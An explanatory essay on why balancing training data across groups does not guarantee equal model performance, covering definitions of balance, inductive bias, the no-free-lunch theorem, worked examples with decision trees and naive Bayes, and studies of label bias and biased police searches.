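# Why balanced training data does not guarantee balanced predictions

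## What balanced data and balanced predictions mean

Machine-learning models often work better for one group of people than for another. A model that reads chest X-rays may miss more disease in women than in men, and a credit model may reject too many young applicants who would have repaid. A common remedy is to balance the training data, the examples the model learns from, so that the groups are equal in number or in some other respect. This often helps, but a model trained on balanced data can still work better for one group. The reasons are easier to follow with exact definitions of balanced data and balanced predictions.

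### Training, testing and measures of error

Most of the models in question are classifiers, functions that take what is known about a case (an applicant's income, the words of a comment) and return a guess about something unknown, usually a yes or a no. *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning, describes how a learning algorithm builds such a function from labelled examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is the known features and y is the answer, or label. A loss function scores each guess, for instance 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Training searches a family of functions for one with a low average loss over the examples.

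That average takes no account of groups. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the expected loss over a whole population as a weighted sum:

R = Σ γ_g · R_g

Here γ_g is the share of group g in the population and R_g is the average loss within that group. If a group makes up 10% of the population and its error rate doubles from 10% to 20%, this alone raises the overall error rate by one percentage point. A rule that caused this increase but cut the error rate of the other 90% by two percentage points would still lower the overall error rate, so training would favour it.

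A model can reach low loss on its training examples by memorising them, so low loss is weak evidence that it will predict new cases well. Developers therefore hold back some of the labelled data as a test set and count the model's errors on it.

This report uses four measures. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive cases that the model marks positive, and specificity is the share of truly negative cases it marks negative. The selection rate is the share of a group's members whom the model marks positive, correctly or not. Accuracy is the share of all cases the model gets right. The invented counts below are for a test set with 200 people from each group, half of them truly positive.

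| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly positive, marked positive | 90 | 70 |
| Truly positive, marked negative | 10 | 30 |
| Truly negative, marked negative | 70 | 90 |
| Truly negative, marked positive | 30 | 10 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Accuracy is the same for both groups, but the model misses three times as many positives in group B. People will care about that difference if a positive prediction leads to a loan or a medical referral.

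Balancing predictions on one measure can also make it impossible to balance them on another. Adult is a widely used set of US census records for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 31% of the men in it and 11% of the women do. A perfect classifier would have a sensitivity of 100% for both groups but would select men almost three times as often as women. A claim that predictions are balanced therefore needs to specify the measure. Group-skewed behaviour, the opposite of balanced predictions, means here a lasting difference between groups in a model's errors, its selection rate or its agreement with the groups' judgments. A difference is lasting if it doesn't vanish when someone retrains the model or draws a new test set.

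### Two kinds of group

Agreement with a group's judgments is on that list because "group" has two meanings in this literature. Usually the groups are the people the data describe, such as patients in X-rays, applicants for credit or people who wrote tweets, but in other work they are the people who supply the labels. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) studied automated content moderation using comments that people had rated for offence. The groups in that study are the raters, who may disagree about the same comment and need not appear in it.

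The model does not make errors on a label group itself, but its predictions can match one group's labels more closely than another's. The closest match is not always with the group whose labels were used in training. In the best-known case, toxic-comment classifiers trained only on women's labels matched men's labels better. A dataset can also involve both kinds of group, as when mostly male raters judge comments about women. Balancing those comments by whom they mention does not balance the raters.

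### Five senses of "balanced"

In the plainest sense, balanced data has the same number of examples from each group, such as 50,000 from group A and 50,000 from group B. In a second sense, each group has the same share of positive labels, so if 30% of the examples from A are positive, 30% of those from B are too, whatever the sizes of the groups. This differs from class balancing, which makes positives and negatives equally common in the data as a whole, regardless of group.

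Equal co-occurrence of group and label is stricter. It requires every combination (A positive, A negative, B positive, B negative) to be the same size, and so it implies both of the senses above. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, call this joint balance, and one of their datasets shows how far it can come apart from equal numbers. The dataset has 100,000 training tweets, in language resembling either African American English or Standard American English, with a happy or sad label taken from the emoji in each tweet. Half the tweets are in each variety and half carry each label. In combination, however, the counts are these:

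| | Happy | Sad |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard American English | 10,000 | 40,000 |

The skew is deliberate. A model can do fairly well here by using the variety of English to predict sentiment. A standard classifier reached 71.6% accuracy, but how often it recognised each sentiment differed by 31 percentage points between the groups. Weighting the two varieties equally would change nothing, because the data already contains equal amounts of each. When Han and colleagues instead balanced the groups within each sentiment label, the gap fell to 21.5 points and accuracy rose to 74.0%.

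Discarding examples from the larger combinations of label and group is one way to even them out, and weighting the examples is another. *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues, 2024) gives the weight as P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y,Z), where Y is the label and Z the group. A happy tweet in African American English gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.4, or 0.625, and a happy tweet in Standard American English gets 2.5. The weights make label and group statistically independent, but they don't make the groups or the labels equally common if they weren't already. In general, then, weighting ensures only the same share of positives in each group.

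Balancing a dataset in one sense can make it less balanced in another. SMOTE is a method that balances labels by generating synthetic examples of the rarer one. *Bias in Machine Learning Software* (2021) reports that using SMOTE to equalise the two income classes in the Adult dataset increases the imbalance in the protected attribute.

When the groups are raters, balance usually means equal numbers of labellers, though even this definition is loose. Ten women who each rate a thousand comments supply as many labels as a hundred men who each rate a hundred, but the women's labels reflect far fewer points of view.

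The last sense, equal information per example, is the hardest to check, since nobody can read it off a count. Rolf and colleagues model the expected loss for a group as

loss_g ≈ σ_g² · n_g^(−p) + τ_g² · n^(−q) + δ_g

where n_g is the number of training examples from the group and n the number from all groups together. The first term is the part that the group's own examples reduce, the second the part that anyone's examples reduce, and δ_g is a floor that no amount of data removes. Suppose σ_g² is four times as large for A as for B, and p is 1/2. With equal numbers, A's first term is four times B's, and A would need sixteen times as many examples to bring it level. When Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of this formula to five real datasets, the estimated constants differed between the groups in each of them, though the estimates were unstable and they advise against reading them literally.

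### Why people balance data, and how much a group's share matters

As the weighted sum above shows, one reason for balancing is that a small group has little influence on an average. A less obvious reason, from the scaling formula, is that a thousand more examples from the majority would teach the model less than a thousand more from the minority. Rolf and colleagues show that if the groups differ only in size, the best share of the training data for group g is proportional to γ_g^(1/(p+1)). With p = 1, a group that makes up 10% of the population should make up 25% of the training data, even if the only aim is the lowest average error for everyone.

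People also balance data to break a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but is not part of the task. Schrouff and colleagues added a band of red or blue noise to images of handwritten digits, so that the colour largely indicated whether the digit was small or large. On test images without that link, accuracy for the worst-served combination of colour and label was 38%, and joint balancing raised it to 84%. Balancing did not help in a variant where the colour depended on the group and the label together, and accuracy for the worst-served combination was zero afterwards. Balancing generally works well, though. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) found that it matched the best specialised methods on standard tests of accuracy for the worst-off group, and trained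 faster.

Missing data can cause serious prediction errors. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) shows that when the only missing examples are positives from one group, the rule with the lowest training error may reject the whole group. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, reports a model that missed fewer than 5% of positives overall but 54% in an under-represented region of the data. The survey also notes that gaps matter much less when they are far from the boundary between positive and negative cases, because extra examples there would not move it.

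In *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, a short paper for the Italian conference Ital-IA in June 2025, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues used seven datasets to test how often under-representation does this kind of damage. They removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's examples from the training data but left the test set unchanged, so they could still count errors for that group. In a separate experiment, they kept all the examples and flipped some of the group's positive training labels to negative. The table gives the resulting gap in sensitivity, the advantaged group's minus the disadvantaged group's, averaged over ten runs.

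| Prediction task and disadvantaged group | Original data | Whole group removed | One in five positive labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult), women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Income (Adult), unmarried people | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Reoffending (Compas), African Americans | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Violent crime (Crime), ethnic minorities | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Employment (Folktables), non-white people | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
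| Credit risk (German), people of 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chest disease (NIH), women | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Skin conditions (Fitzpatrick17k), dark skin | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

Removing a group entirely widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons. For income and gender, removing all women did about as much harm as mislabelling a fifth of the high-earning women. Ceccon and colleagues conclude that the field overstates the effect of under-representation in training and that biased labels are the greater danger.

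This result has limits. Ceccon and colleagues' "unbiased" test set is a random sample of the original dataset, so it keeps any errors in the original labels. They also only reduced the disadvantaged group's share, from its existing level down to zero, and never raised it to equal numbers. That group made up only 11% of the employment data, so there was little to remove. Women were nearly half of the chest X-ray data, and there the gap did widen. Ceccon and colleagues attribute the difference to these starting proportions. They warn against using the findings to excuse neglect of inclusion, and suggest using scarce, well-labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first.

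Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, offer an account of why a group's share of the data matters in some cases and hardly at all in others. They varied the share from 0 to 100% while keeping the total fixed. A chest X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any in the final stage, but a skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them in that stage. The distance between the two groups in the model's internal representation, the list of numbers a network computes from each input before producing its output, predicted how much the share mattered. For example, a model that classifies digits as odd or even can handle red digits without training on them, but it has to train on digits above five to handle those. The researchers also prove a bound for models that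 share one fixed representation. If the groups' representations, compared within each label, differ by at most ε, then changing the groups' shares moves a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. In their data, demographic groups tended to lie closer together than groups defined by the type of image, which fits the Ital-IA result. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) also fits that result. It studied intensive-care records and found no significant relationship between a change in a subgroup's share and the change in its performance.

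### From balanced data to balanced predictions

None of this settles what happens when the groups are already equal. The usual expectation is that a model will then make errors at the same rate for both. That expectation rests on an argument that people seldom spell out. Take training data with equal numbers of examples from A and B and the same share of positives in each. The argument needs four premises:

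1. Equal numbers carry equal information about each group. In the scaling formula, the constants are the same for A and B, including the floor δ_g.
2. One model can fit both groups. Among the rules open to the algorithm, at least one is as good for each group as the best rule for that group alone.
3. The learner has no preference among fitting rules that tracks the group. Training data usually leave several rules about equally good, and whatever makes the algorithm settle on one of them, its inductive bias, does not favour rules that suit A over rules that suit B.
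4. The test measures each group's errors equally well. The test labels are as reliable for A as for B, and there are enough cases of both.

If the first two premises hold, the data are equally informative about each group, and the algorithm does not have to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other. If the third also holds, the choice among the remaining rules favours neither group, so the true error rates should be equal apart from chance. The fourth implies that the measured rates should be equal too. The same argument applies to label groups, with disagreement in place of error. The premises are sufficient together, but none is strictly necessary, because two failures can cancel. For example, a model that is less accurate for B may appear equally accurate for both groups on a test whose labels are wrong in the same direction as the model's errors.

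## Inductive bias and how it can favour a group

One premise of the argument that balanced data leads to balanced predictions is that the learner's inductive bias, its preference for some rules over others that also fit the training data, does not favour either group. A learner needs some inductive bias to generalise, so the premise holds only if that bias suits both groups equally well.

### What the term means

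The computer scientist Tom Mitchell gave the usual definition of inductive bias in a 1980 paper, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. As Gordon and desJardins quote it, a bias is "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples. The choice matters because rules that fit the training data equally well can disagree about new cases.

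Lecture notes by Riddle (1998) define inductive bias more strictly, as a set of assumptions. The inductive bias of a learning algorithm L is a minimal set of assertions B such that, for any training examples D and any new case x, the label L gives to x follows logically from B, D and the description of x. B is therefore what someone would have to assume to deduce L's predictions from the data. Riddle's example is candidate elimination, an algorithm that starts with a fixed list of rules and removes those that contradict the data. Its bias is the assertion that the true rule is on the list.

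Neither definition mentions people, which separates inductive bias from prejudice. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, a philosophical paper on algorithmic bias, Stinson (2022) distinguishes bias in the moral sense, meaning unfair discrimination, from bias in the technical senses. An algorithm's bias towards straight lines involves no attitude to anyone, but it can still lead to unfair results.

Two of the technical senses of "bias" are also easy to confuse with inductive bias. Stinson imagines a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a bulletin board, so that mostly tall people take part. The sample has a selection bias, which is a bias in the data, and an estimate of the population's average height based on it will tend to be too high. Statisticians call that tendency the bias of the estimator, defined as the gap between its average over many samples and the true value. A perfectly random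 sample would remove both biases, but an algorithm fitting a rule to that sample would still need a way to choose among the rules that fit.

In fairness research, "bias" usually describes the trained model. Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, sorted 415 papers and found that the word mainly refers to either uneven performance across groups or a statistical dependence of predictions on group membership. They excluded papers on inductive bias as a separate subject. Inductive bias is a property of the learner, and it can cause both of these kinds of bias in the trained model.

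### Why a learner needs preferences

A small example illustrates Mitchell's argument. Suppose an algorithm must learn to diagnose an illness from three yes-or-no inputs: whether the patient belongs to group A or group B, has a fever, and has a rash. There are eight possible kinds of patient, and so 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The training data cover six kinds, three from each group. In both groups, patients with neither symptom are healthy and patients with exactly one symptom are ill. The data are balanced in number and in the share of positive labels, but they include nobody with both symptoms.

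Four of the 256 rules fit all six training cases, one for each way of labelling the two missing kinds of patient. For each missing kind, two of these rules give "ill" and two give "healthy", so a majority vote is tied. A learner that treats all fitting rules alike can therefore repeat the labels it has seen but has no grounds for labelling the missing kinds. Mitchell concluded that generalising requires a bias.

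In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorem, which compares learners that have preferences. Suppose the learner guesses that patients with both symptoms are ill, as most people would.

| True label, group A patient with both symptoms | True label, group B patient with both symptoms | Result of guessing "ill" for both |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill | Right for both groups |
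| Ill | Healthy | Right for A only |
| Healthy | Ill | Right for B only |
| Healthy | Healthy | Wrong for both groups |

If the four possibilities are equally likely, the average error on the missing cases is one half. Any other pair of guesses has the same average error and only changes which row has which result. More generally, according to the theorem, every learning algorithm has the same average error on cases outside its training data when all possible labellings are given equal weight. In two of the four rows, a learner trained on balanced data is right about one group and wrong about the other.

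### What the theorem shows

The dispute over the theorem is mostly about the equal weights. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, object that using equal weights amounts to assuming that learning is impossible, since past cases then carry no information about new ones. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) makes the same point with an example in which a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

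Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, replies that the theorem does not recommend equal weights, which are only a tool for comparing algorithms. Showing that real problems are unevenly distributed does not show which algorithm the unevenness favours. Wolpert's example is cross-validation, which means choosing the algorithm that does best on held-out data. Choosing the one that does worst would beat cross-validation on as many possible problems as it would lose on, so preferring cross-validation assumes something about the world, though hardly any scientist disputes that assumption.

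In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) try to identify the assumption that makes learning work. Almost all datasets drawn uniformly at random are incompressible, meaning no short program could reproduce them. Real datasets compress well, and neural networks tend towards rules that are also compressible. Goldblum and colleagues rearranged tables of data on advertising clicks and airline delays as images, then trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised well even though the "images" had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and so did language models with random, untrained weights. From these results, they infer that a single kind of learner can do well on a wide range of real problems.

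I don't think that finding settles whether a preference favours one group, because a preference that suits most tasks on average can still suit one group better within a task.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker reading of the theorem that needs no weights. On this reading, every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. If one group's pattern is such a situation and the other's is not, the algorithm will perform unequally on the two groups.

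### Where the preferences sit

The most visible preference is the class of rules the algorithm may choose from. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, so it can never learn a rule of another form. The algorithm that adjusted British A-level grades in 2020, after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, had a similar restriction. As Stinson describes it, the algorithm tied predicted grades so closely to a school's past results that a student could not get an A* if nobody at the school had ever had one. The training data included every school's record, but on average, students at private schools gained and students at state schools in poor areas lost.

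The choice of features matters too, since a rule that is complicated in terms of one set of features may be simple in terms of another. Many algorithms also add a penalty on complexity and minimise

average loss + λ · complexity

where a larger λ makes the algorithm give up more accuracy for a simpler rule. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls preferences that leave every rule available soft inductive biases, in contrast to restrictions on the class, and argues that learners do not need the restrictions.

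The remaining preferences come from the training procedure. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the answer 2. Any weights that add up to 2 fit perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest, ends at (1, 1) if it starts from (0, 0), but stays at (2, 0) if it starts there. For a new case with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the first model predicts 1 and the second predicts 2. If the first run stopped early, at (0.5, 0.5), the prediction would be 0.5. Developers often stop when accuracy on held-out data levels off, as BYU's course slides *Inductive Bias* recommend. In large models, the starting weights usually come from pretraining, the general training that precedes training for a specific task.

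### A straight line and an exclusive-or

In another version of the example of patients with fevers and rashes, the training data contain all eight combinations of group, fever and rash in equal numbers. In group A, patients are ill exactly when they have a fever. In group B, they are ill exactly when they have one of the two symptoms but not both, a pattern called exclusive-or. There is no noise, and half of each group is ill. The data are therefore balanced in group size, in the share of positive labels and across every combination of group and label.

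On a graph with fever on one axis and rash on the other, a straight line separates the ill from the healthy in group A. In group B, the ill patients occupy two opposite corners and the healthy patients the other two, so no straight line separates them, and the best line classifies only three of the four corners correctly. The table shows how several learners classify the same patients.

| Learner | Accuracy for A | Accuracy for B |
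|---|---|---|
| Linear rule with the fewest training errors | 100% | 75% |
| Logistic regression | 100% | 50% |
| Decision tree, no penalty on size | 100% | 100% |
| Decision tree, penalty of 0.1 per leaf | 100% | 50% |
| Linear rule that sees only the group and whether exactly one symptom is present | 50% | 100% |

Logistic regression, the most common linear classifier, estimates probabilities rather than directly minimising the number of errors. Across all patients, three quarters of those with a fever are ill, and a rash makes no difference on average. The algorithm therefore relies on fever alone, which predicts illness perfectly in group A but no better than chance in group B.

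A decision tree applies a series of tests and assigns a prediction at each end point, or leaf. Here, a tree that tests for fever, then group, then (for B only) rash has six leaves and diagnoses every patient correctly. A tree that tests only for fever has two leaves and misdiagnoses a quarter of all patients, every one of them in B. The four extra leaves reduce the overall error rate by 0.25, or 0.0625 per leaf. If the penalty is 0.1 per leaf, pruning removes them because the penalty is larger than the reduction in error.

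Adding more patients of the same kinds would not change any of these figures. Training a separate linear model for group B would not help either, because it could still get at most three corners right.

The skew comes from the combination of the learner and the data. The tree learns B's awkward pattern without difficulty, so the data alone can't explain the skew. The linear learner can't explain it alone either, because its disadvantage for B becomes an advantage in the last row, where only the features have changed. Wolpert expresses the same idea for learning in general with a formula in which performance depends on how well a list of numbers describing the algorithm matches another describing the problems it meets. When a dataset contains two groups with different patterns, the algorithm can match one better than the other. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) likewise treats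 the advantage of one network design over another as highly dependent on the data and the task.

One of the two sides can still be easier to change than the other. In the example, collecting more patients would not help the linear learner, but a new feature or a different class of rules might solve the problem. If the training data had lacked B patients with both symptoms, however, the unpenalised tree's predictions for them would also have been guesses, and a few examples would have been enough to correct them.

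### Is algorithmic bias a data problem?

In June 2020, two well-known researchers argued publicly about this question. PULSE, a system from Duke University that turns blurred photographs into sharp faces, had turned a blurred photograph of Barack Obama into a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He pointed out that the system relied on a collection of mostly white faces and predicted that with a dataset from Senegal everyone would look African. Timnit Gebru, then co-leader of Google's ethical AI team, replied, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." VentureBeat reported that she referred LeCun to a tutorial whose message was that fairness concerns society as well as datasets and mathematics.

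The two were partly arguing about different things. LeCun later explained, in remarks quoted by The Gradient, an online magazine that collected the exchange, that the tweet was about this one system and not about inductive bias in the sense of learning theory. LeCun also listed features, architecture, the objective function and deployment as causes of societal bias, but maintained that data were now the primary source because modern networks learn their own features from raw inputs. Choosing between logistic regression and a neural network, LeCun argued, would not make a system "intrinsically biased towards people of certain types". This is right about the learner taken alone, since logistic regression has no built-in preference for group A, but the example of the patients shows that the choice of learner can still create a gap between groups.

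In the 2021 paper *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*, Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, argues that design choices such as the length of training, or the use of privacy techniques that add noise, can change a model's accuracy for under-represented groups. Repairing the data is also demanding because, as *Bias in the Machine?* summarises, developers must know in advance which attributes will matter and have complete, reliable labels for them. Hooker makes a strong case against the claim that data are the only cause of bias, but her case is less direct evidence about balanced data because it concerns under-represented groups.

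Stinson adds a case in which repairing the data makes no sense. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order, then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. The list of names was accurate, so changing the data would have meant renaming the children. Stinson also distinguishes where a bias occurs from who is responsible for it, two questions that much of the Twitter argument confused, so finding a problem in the data does not excuse the people who collected them.

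There is a better argument for the data view than LeCun's first tweet. Modern networks are flexible enough to represent almost any pattern, so their inductive biases are mostly soft preferences, which matter less as the data become more decisive. If both groups have plenty of accurate, informative examples, a flexible learner should eventually fit both, like the unpenalised tree. On this view, a persistent gap usually means that one group's examples are too few, too noisy or missing something important, so the natural remedy is to change the data. Simple balancing has done well against more specialised methods, which supports this view. The retraining of PULSE gives weaker support. *Image Resolution in Black and White* reports that the model's accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79% to 90% after its developers retrained it on more diverse faces.

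Developers rarely have enough data to settle every case, and the learner's preferences decide the rest. More data may eventually override those preferences, but how many examples a group needs depends partly on the learner, so a shortage of information is not always just a fault in the data. When deciding how to address a particular gap between groups, it is more useful to change the data and the learner separately and see which change closes it.

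### Biased decisions can produce favourable predictions

Even when the data are plainly biased, the direction of the resulting skew is not obvious. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, analyse police searches in which officers apply a lower threshold of suspicion to African Americans. An officer searches someone if

estimated chance of contraband ≥ c − τR

where c is the usual threshold, R is 1 for African Americans and 0 for white people, and τ is the strength of the officer's bias. The officer also sees things that never enter the records, such as how nervous a person looks.

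In a hypothetical group of African Americans who look identical in the records, half seem nervous and half seem calm. Of the nervous half, 40% carry contraband, compared with 10% of the calm half. Unbiased officers use the usual search threshold of 30%, so they search only the nervous half. Biased officers lower the threshold to 5% and search everyone. The table shows the average a model would learn for these people, depending on what its developers train it to predict.

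| What the model predicts | Unbiased officers | Biased officers |
|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people whom officers searched | 40% | 25% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 100% |
| Whether officers search the person and find contraband, using everyone | 20% | 25% |

In the first row, more bias makes the predictions more favourable, because indiscriminate searches bring more innocent people into the data. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal and prove that it holds throughout their model. In the other two rows, the algorithm inherits the officers' bias. The reversal also occurs in hiring, where prejudice results in fewer records of the disadvantaged group. A manager who holds Black applicants to a higher standard hires only the most promising of them, so a model trained on the performance of past employees overestimates later Black applicants.

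Rambachan and Roth checked the result with records of street searches in New York from 2008 to 2013. They removed selected searches to simulate different levels of bias and treated the officers' stated reasons for each stop as the information missing from the records. As the simulated bias grew, a model trained to predict contraband among the people searched placed fewer African Americans in the riskier half. Models trained to predict either of the other two outcomes placed more African Americans there.

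The proof assumes that officers accurately record what they find, so it does not cover planted or ignored evidence. It also assumes that the model can use race or reconstruct it from other features; otherwise, more biased officers can either widen or narrow the gap between groups. The proof compares more biased officers with less biased ones, so it does not establish whether the predictions are fair in either case. The result does not depend on inductive bias, because Rambachan and Roth assume that the algorithm finds the best possible prediction from the recorded features.

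## One model for groups that follow different patterns

The argument that balanced data leads to balanced predictions also depends on one model being able to fit both groups. In the earlier example of patients with fevers and rashes, a decision tree could do this because it could split the patients by group, but a straight line could not. If the inputs don't reveal group membership and the groups need different rules, even the most flexible model can't follow both rules, and it may be less accurate for one group than the other.

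### A test score for one group, grades for the other

*Unfair AI* (Haider, Clifton and Zhou, 2022) describes such a case. An imaginary college uses a test score and a grade average to predict which applicants are qualified. The two groups of applicants are equal in size and have the same share of qualified applicants, and every label is correct. The paper calls the groups privileged and unprivileged; here they are A and B. Group membership is not an input to the model, in keeping with legal requirements in many countries.

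The groups differ in which feature is informative. The table shows the average values, on arbitrary scales.

| | Test score, qualified | Test score, unqualified | Grades, qualified | Grades, unqualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 13 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Group B | 8 | 8 | 10 | 0 |

Test scores reveal nothing about applicants from B, and grades reveal nothing about applicants from A. Individual values vary around these averages in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. To measure how informative a feature is, Haider and colleagues use the separation between the qualified and the unqualified:

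separation = |μ₁ − μ₂| / σ

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the two averages. Test scores have a standard deviation of 2, so their separation for A is 10/2 = 5. In one version of the experiment, grades also have a standard deviation of 2 and are just as informative for B. In the other, their standard deviation is 5, so the separation for B is only 2. When half the applicants are qualified, a model trained on A alone is then 99.4% accurate and a model trained on B alone 84.4%.

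Haider and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier on both groups together. The classifier estimates how each feature is distributed among positives and among negatives, then combines the evidence as if the features were independent within each class. The table gives its selection rates and false positive rates, with group A listed before group B in each cell. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants the classifier accepts (100% minus specificity).

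| Share qualified | Selection rate, equally informative features | Selection rate, grades less informative | False positive rate, grades less informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20.7%, 21.0% | 21.1%, 15.4% | 0.3%, 7.2% |
| 50% | 50.1%, 49.8% | 49.9%, 49.4% | 3.0%, 25.9% |
| 75% | 78.6%, 78.8% | 78.3%, 85.6% | 13.6%, 61.3% |

When the features are equally informative for both groups, the gap in selection rates almost disappears, and the false positive rates differ by less than one percentage point. The joint model is still less accurate than separate models. If 25% of applicants are qualified, its selection and false positive rates imply an accuracy of about 95% for each group, compared with more than 99% for separate models. Different patterns therefore made the joint model less accurate for both groups, but they skewed it only when the features were also less informative for one group.

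The model selects fewer people from B when qualified applicants are rare and more when they are common. In the second case, many of the extra places go to unqualified applicants, which Haider and colleagues compare to colleges admitting students who are likely to drop out with debts.

### How the skew arises

The calculation behind these results is short. In the pooled data, average test scores differ by 5 points between qualified and unqualified applicants, half the difference within A, because B contributes no difference at all. The same is true of grades, with the groups reversed. Grades are more spread out, however, so naive Bayes gives them less weight. With the numbers above, it accepts an applicant if

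0.49 · (test score − 8) + 0.16 · (grades − 5) + log(α / (1 − α)) ≥ 0

where α is the share of applicants who are qualified. The first two terms add up to 2.4 for a typical qualified applicant from A and −2.4 for a typical unqualified one. For B, the corresponding totals are only 0.8 and −0.8. If a quarter of applicants are qualified, the logarithm is −1.1 and an applicant needs a total of at least 1.1. The typical qualified applicant from A passes easily, but the typical qualified applicant from B, with a test score of 8 and grades of 10, is rejected. If three quarters are qualified, the threshold falls to −1.1 and even the typical unqualified applicant from B gets in.

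Haider and colleagues derive the general result for two features. Sensitivity is higher for A and the false positive rate is higher for B whenever grades are the noisier feature. The selection rate is higher for A when

(K − 1) · log(α / (1 − α)) < 0

The formula calculates K from the features' variances in the pooled data and within the groups. Pooling groups with different averages always increases the variance, so K is greater than 1, and here it is about 2. The sign therefore depends only on the logarithm, which is negative when fewer than half the applicants are qualified. When exactly half are qualified, the selection rates are equal even though the error rates are not.

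A shortage of places makes the gap much larger. The college ranked applicants by their estimated probability of being qualified and admitted the top 10%. When half of all applicants were qualified, it admitted 17.3% of A and 2.7% of B. When three quarters were qualified, it admitted 18.1% of A and 1.9% of B. The gap arose because the model was more certain about A's strong applicants than about B's. Almost everyone admitted was qualified, so a check for wrongly admitted students would not have revealed the gap. When there were places for 90% of applicants and half were qualified, the college accepted 95.5% of the unqualified applicants from B and 64.7% of those from A.

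### Missing information or inductive bias?

Haider and colleagues' comparison of learners suggests that inductive bias contributes to the skew, although they present the skew as a property of the Bayes-optimal classifier, the rule with the fewest possible errors given the features. If that were right, inductive bias would matter little, since no learner could do better without more information. They trained two other standard classifiers on the same data: a support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide margin between the classes, and a decision tree limited to five levels. The accuracies and overall errors below follow from the selection and false positive rates they report for the case where 25% of applicants are qualified. The last row comes from a numerical calculation using the distributions in the experiment.

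| Learner | Selection rate, A and B | Accuracy, A and B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 21.1%, 15.4% | 95.7%, 79.6% | 12.4% |
| Support vector machine | 21.7%, 19.4% | 94.5%, 83.6% | 11.0% |
| Decision tree | 21.7%, 21.7% | 93.7%, 83.2% | 11.6% |
| Best possible rule without group membership | 23.0%, 21.4% | 95.3%, 83.6% | 10.5% |

Naive Bayes makes the most errors of the three trained models, so it can't be optimal for the pooled data. It also has the highest overall error when 50% or 75% of applicants are qualified. Naive Bayes would be optimal if the features of each class followed a single bell curve and were independent of each other. Both conditions hold within each group, but the pooled data mix two groups. Among qualified applicants, those with very high test scores mostly come from A and have middling grades, while those with very high grades mostly come from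 B and have middling test scores. The features are therefore negatively related within the class. The best rule accounts for this by relying more on grades when the test score is near 8, where the score is uninformative. It accepts the typical qualified applicant from B, whom naive Bayes rejects.

The gap in selection rates comes mostly from naive Bayes's inductive bias, its assumption of independent bell curves. The best possible rule also selects more people from A, but the gap is only 1.6 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for naive Bayes. The gap in accuracy comes mostly from missing information. It is 16 points for naive Bayes, 11.7 under the best possible rule, and 12.2 even when each group has its own model, so a better learner would remove only about a quarter of it.

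Adding features also affected the two gaps differently. *Identifying Induced Bias in Machine Learning* (Haider, 2024), a dissertation that extends the paper, repeated the experiment with ten features, three of them informative for each group. The gap in naive Bayes's selection rates shrank to 2 points or less, but the gap in its false positive rates still ranged from 7 to 38 points, depending on the share of qualified applicants. Decision trees also produced skewed results, but without the regular reversal from favouring A to favouring B.

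### Evidence from real data

The experiment shows that unequal information can skew a model, but not how often this happens. Heart attack diagnosis is one plausible real case. Doctors have long taught people to watch for chest pain, yet women are more likely than men to have other symptoms, such as shortness of breath, nausea and back or jaw pain. A dataset that records only chest pain would describe men's heart attacks better, however many women it included. Haider and colleagues argue that such gaps are common because system designers choose the features that seem natural to them.

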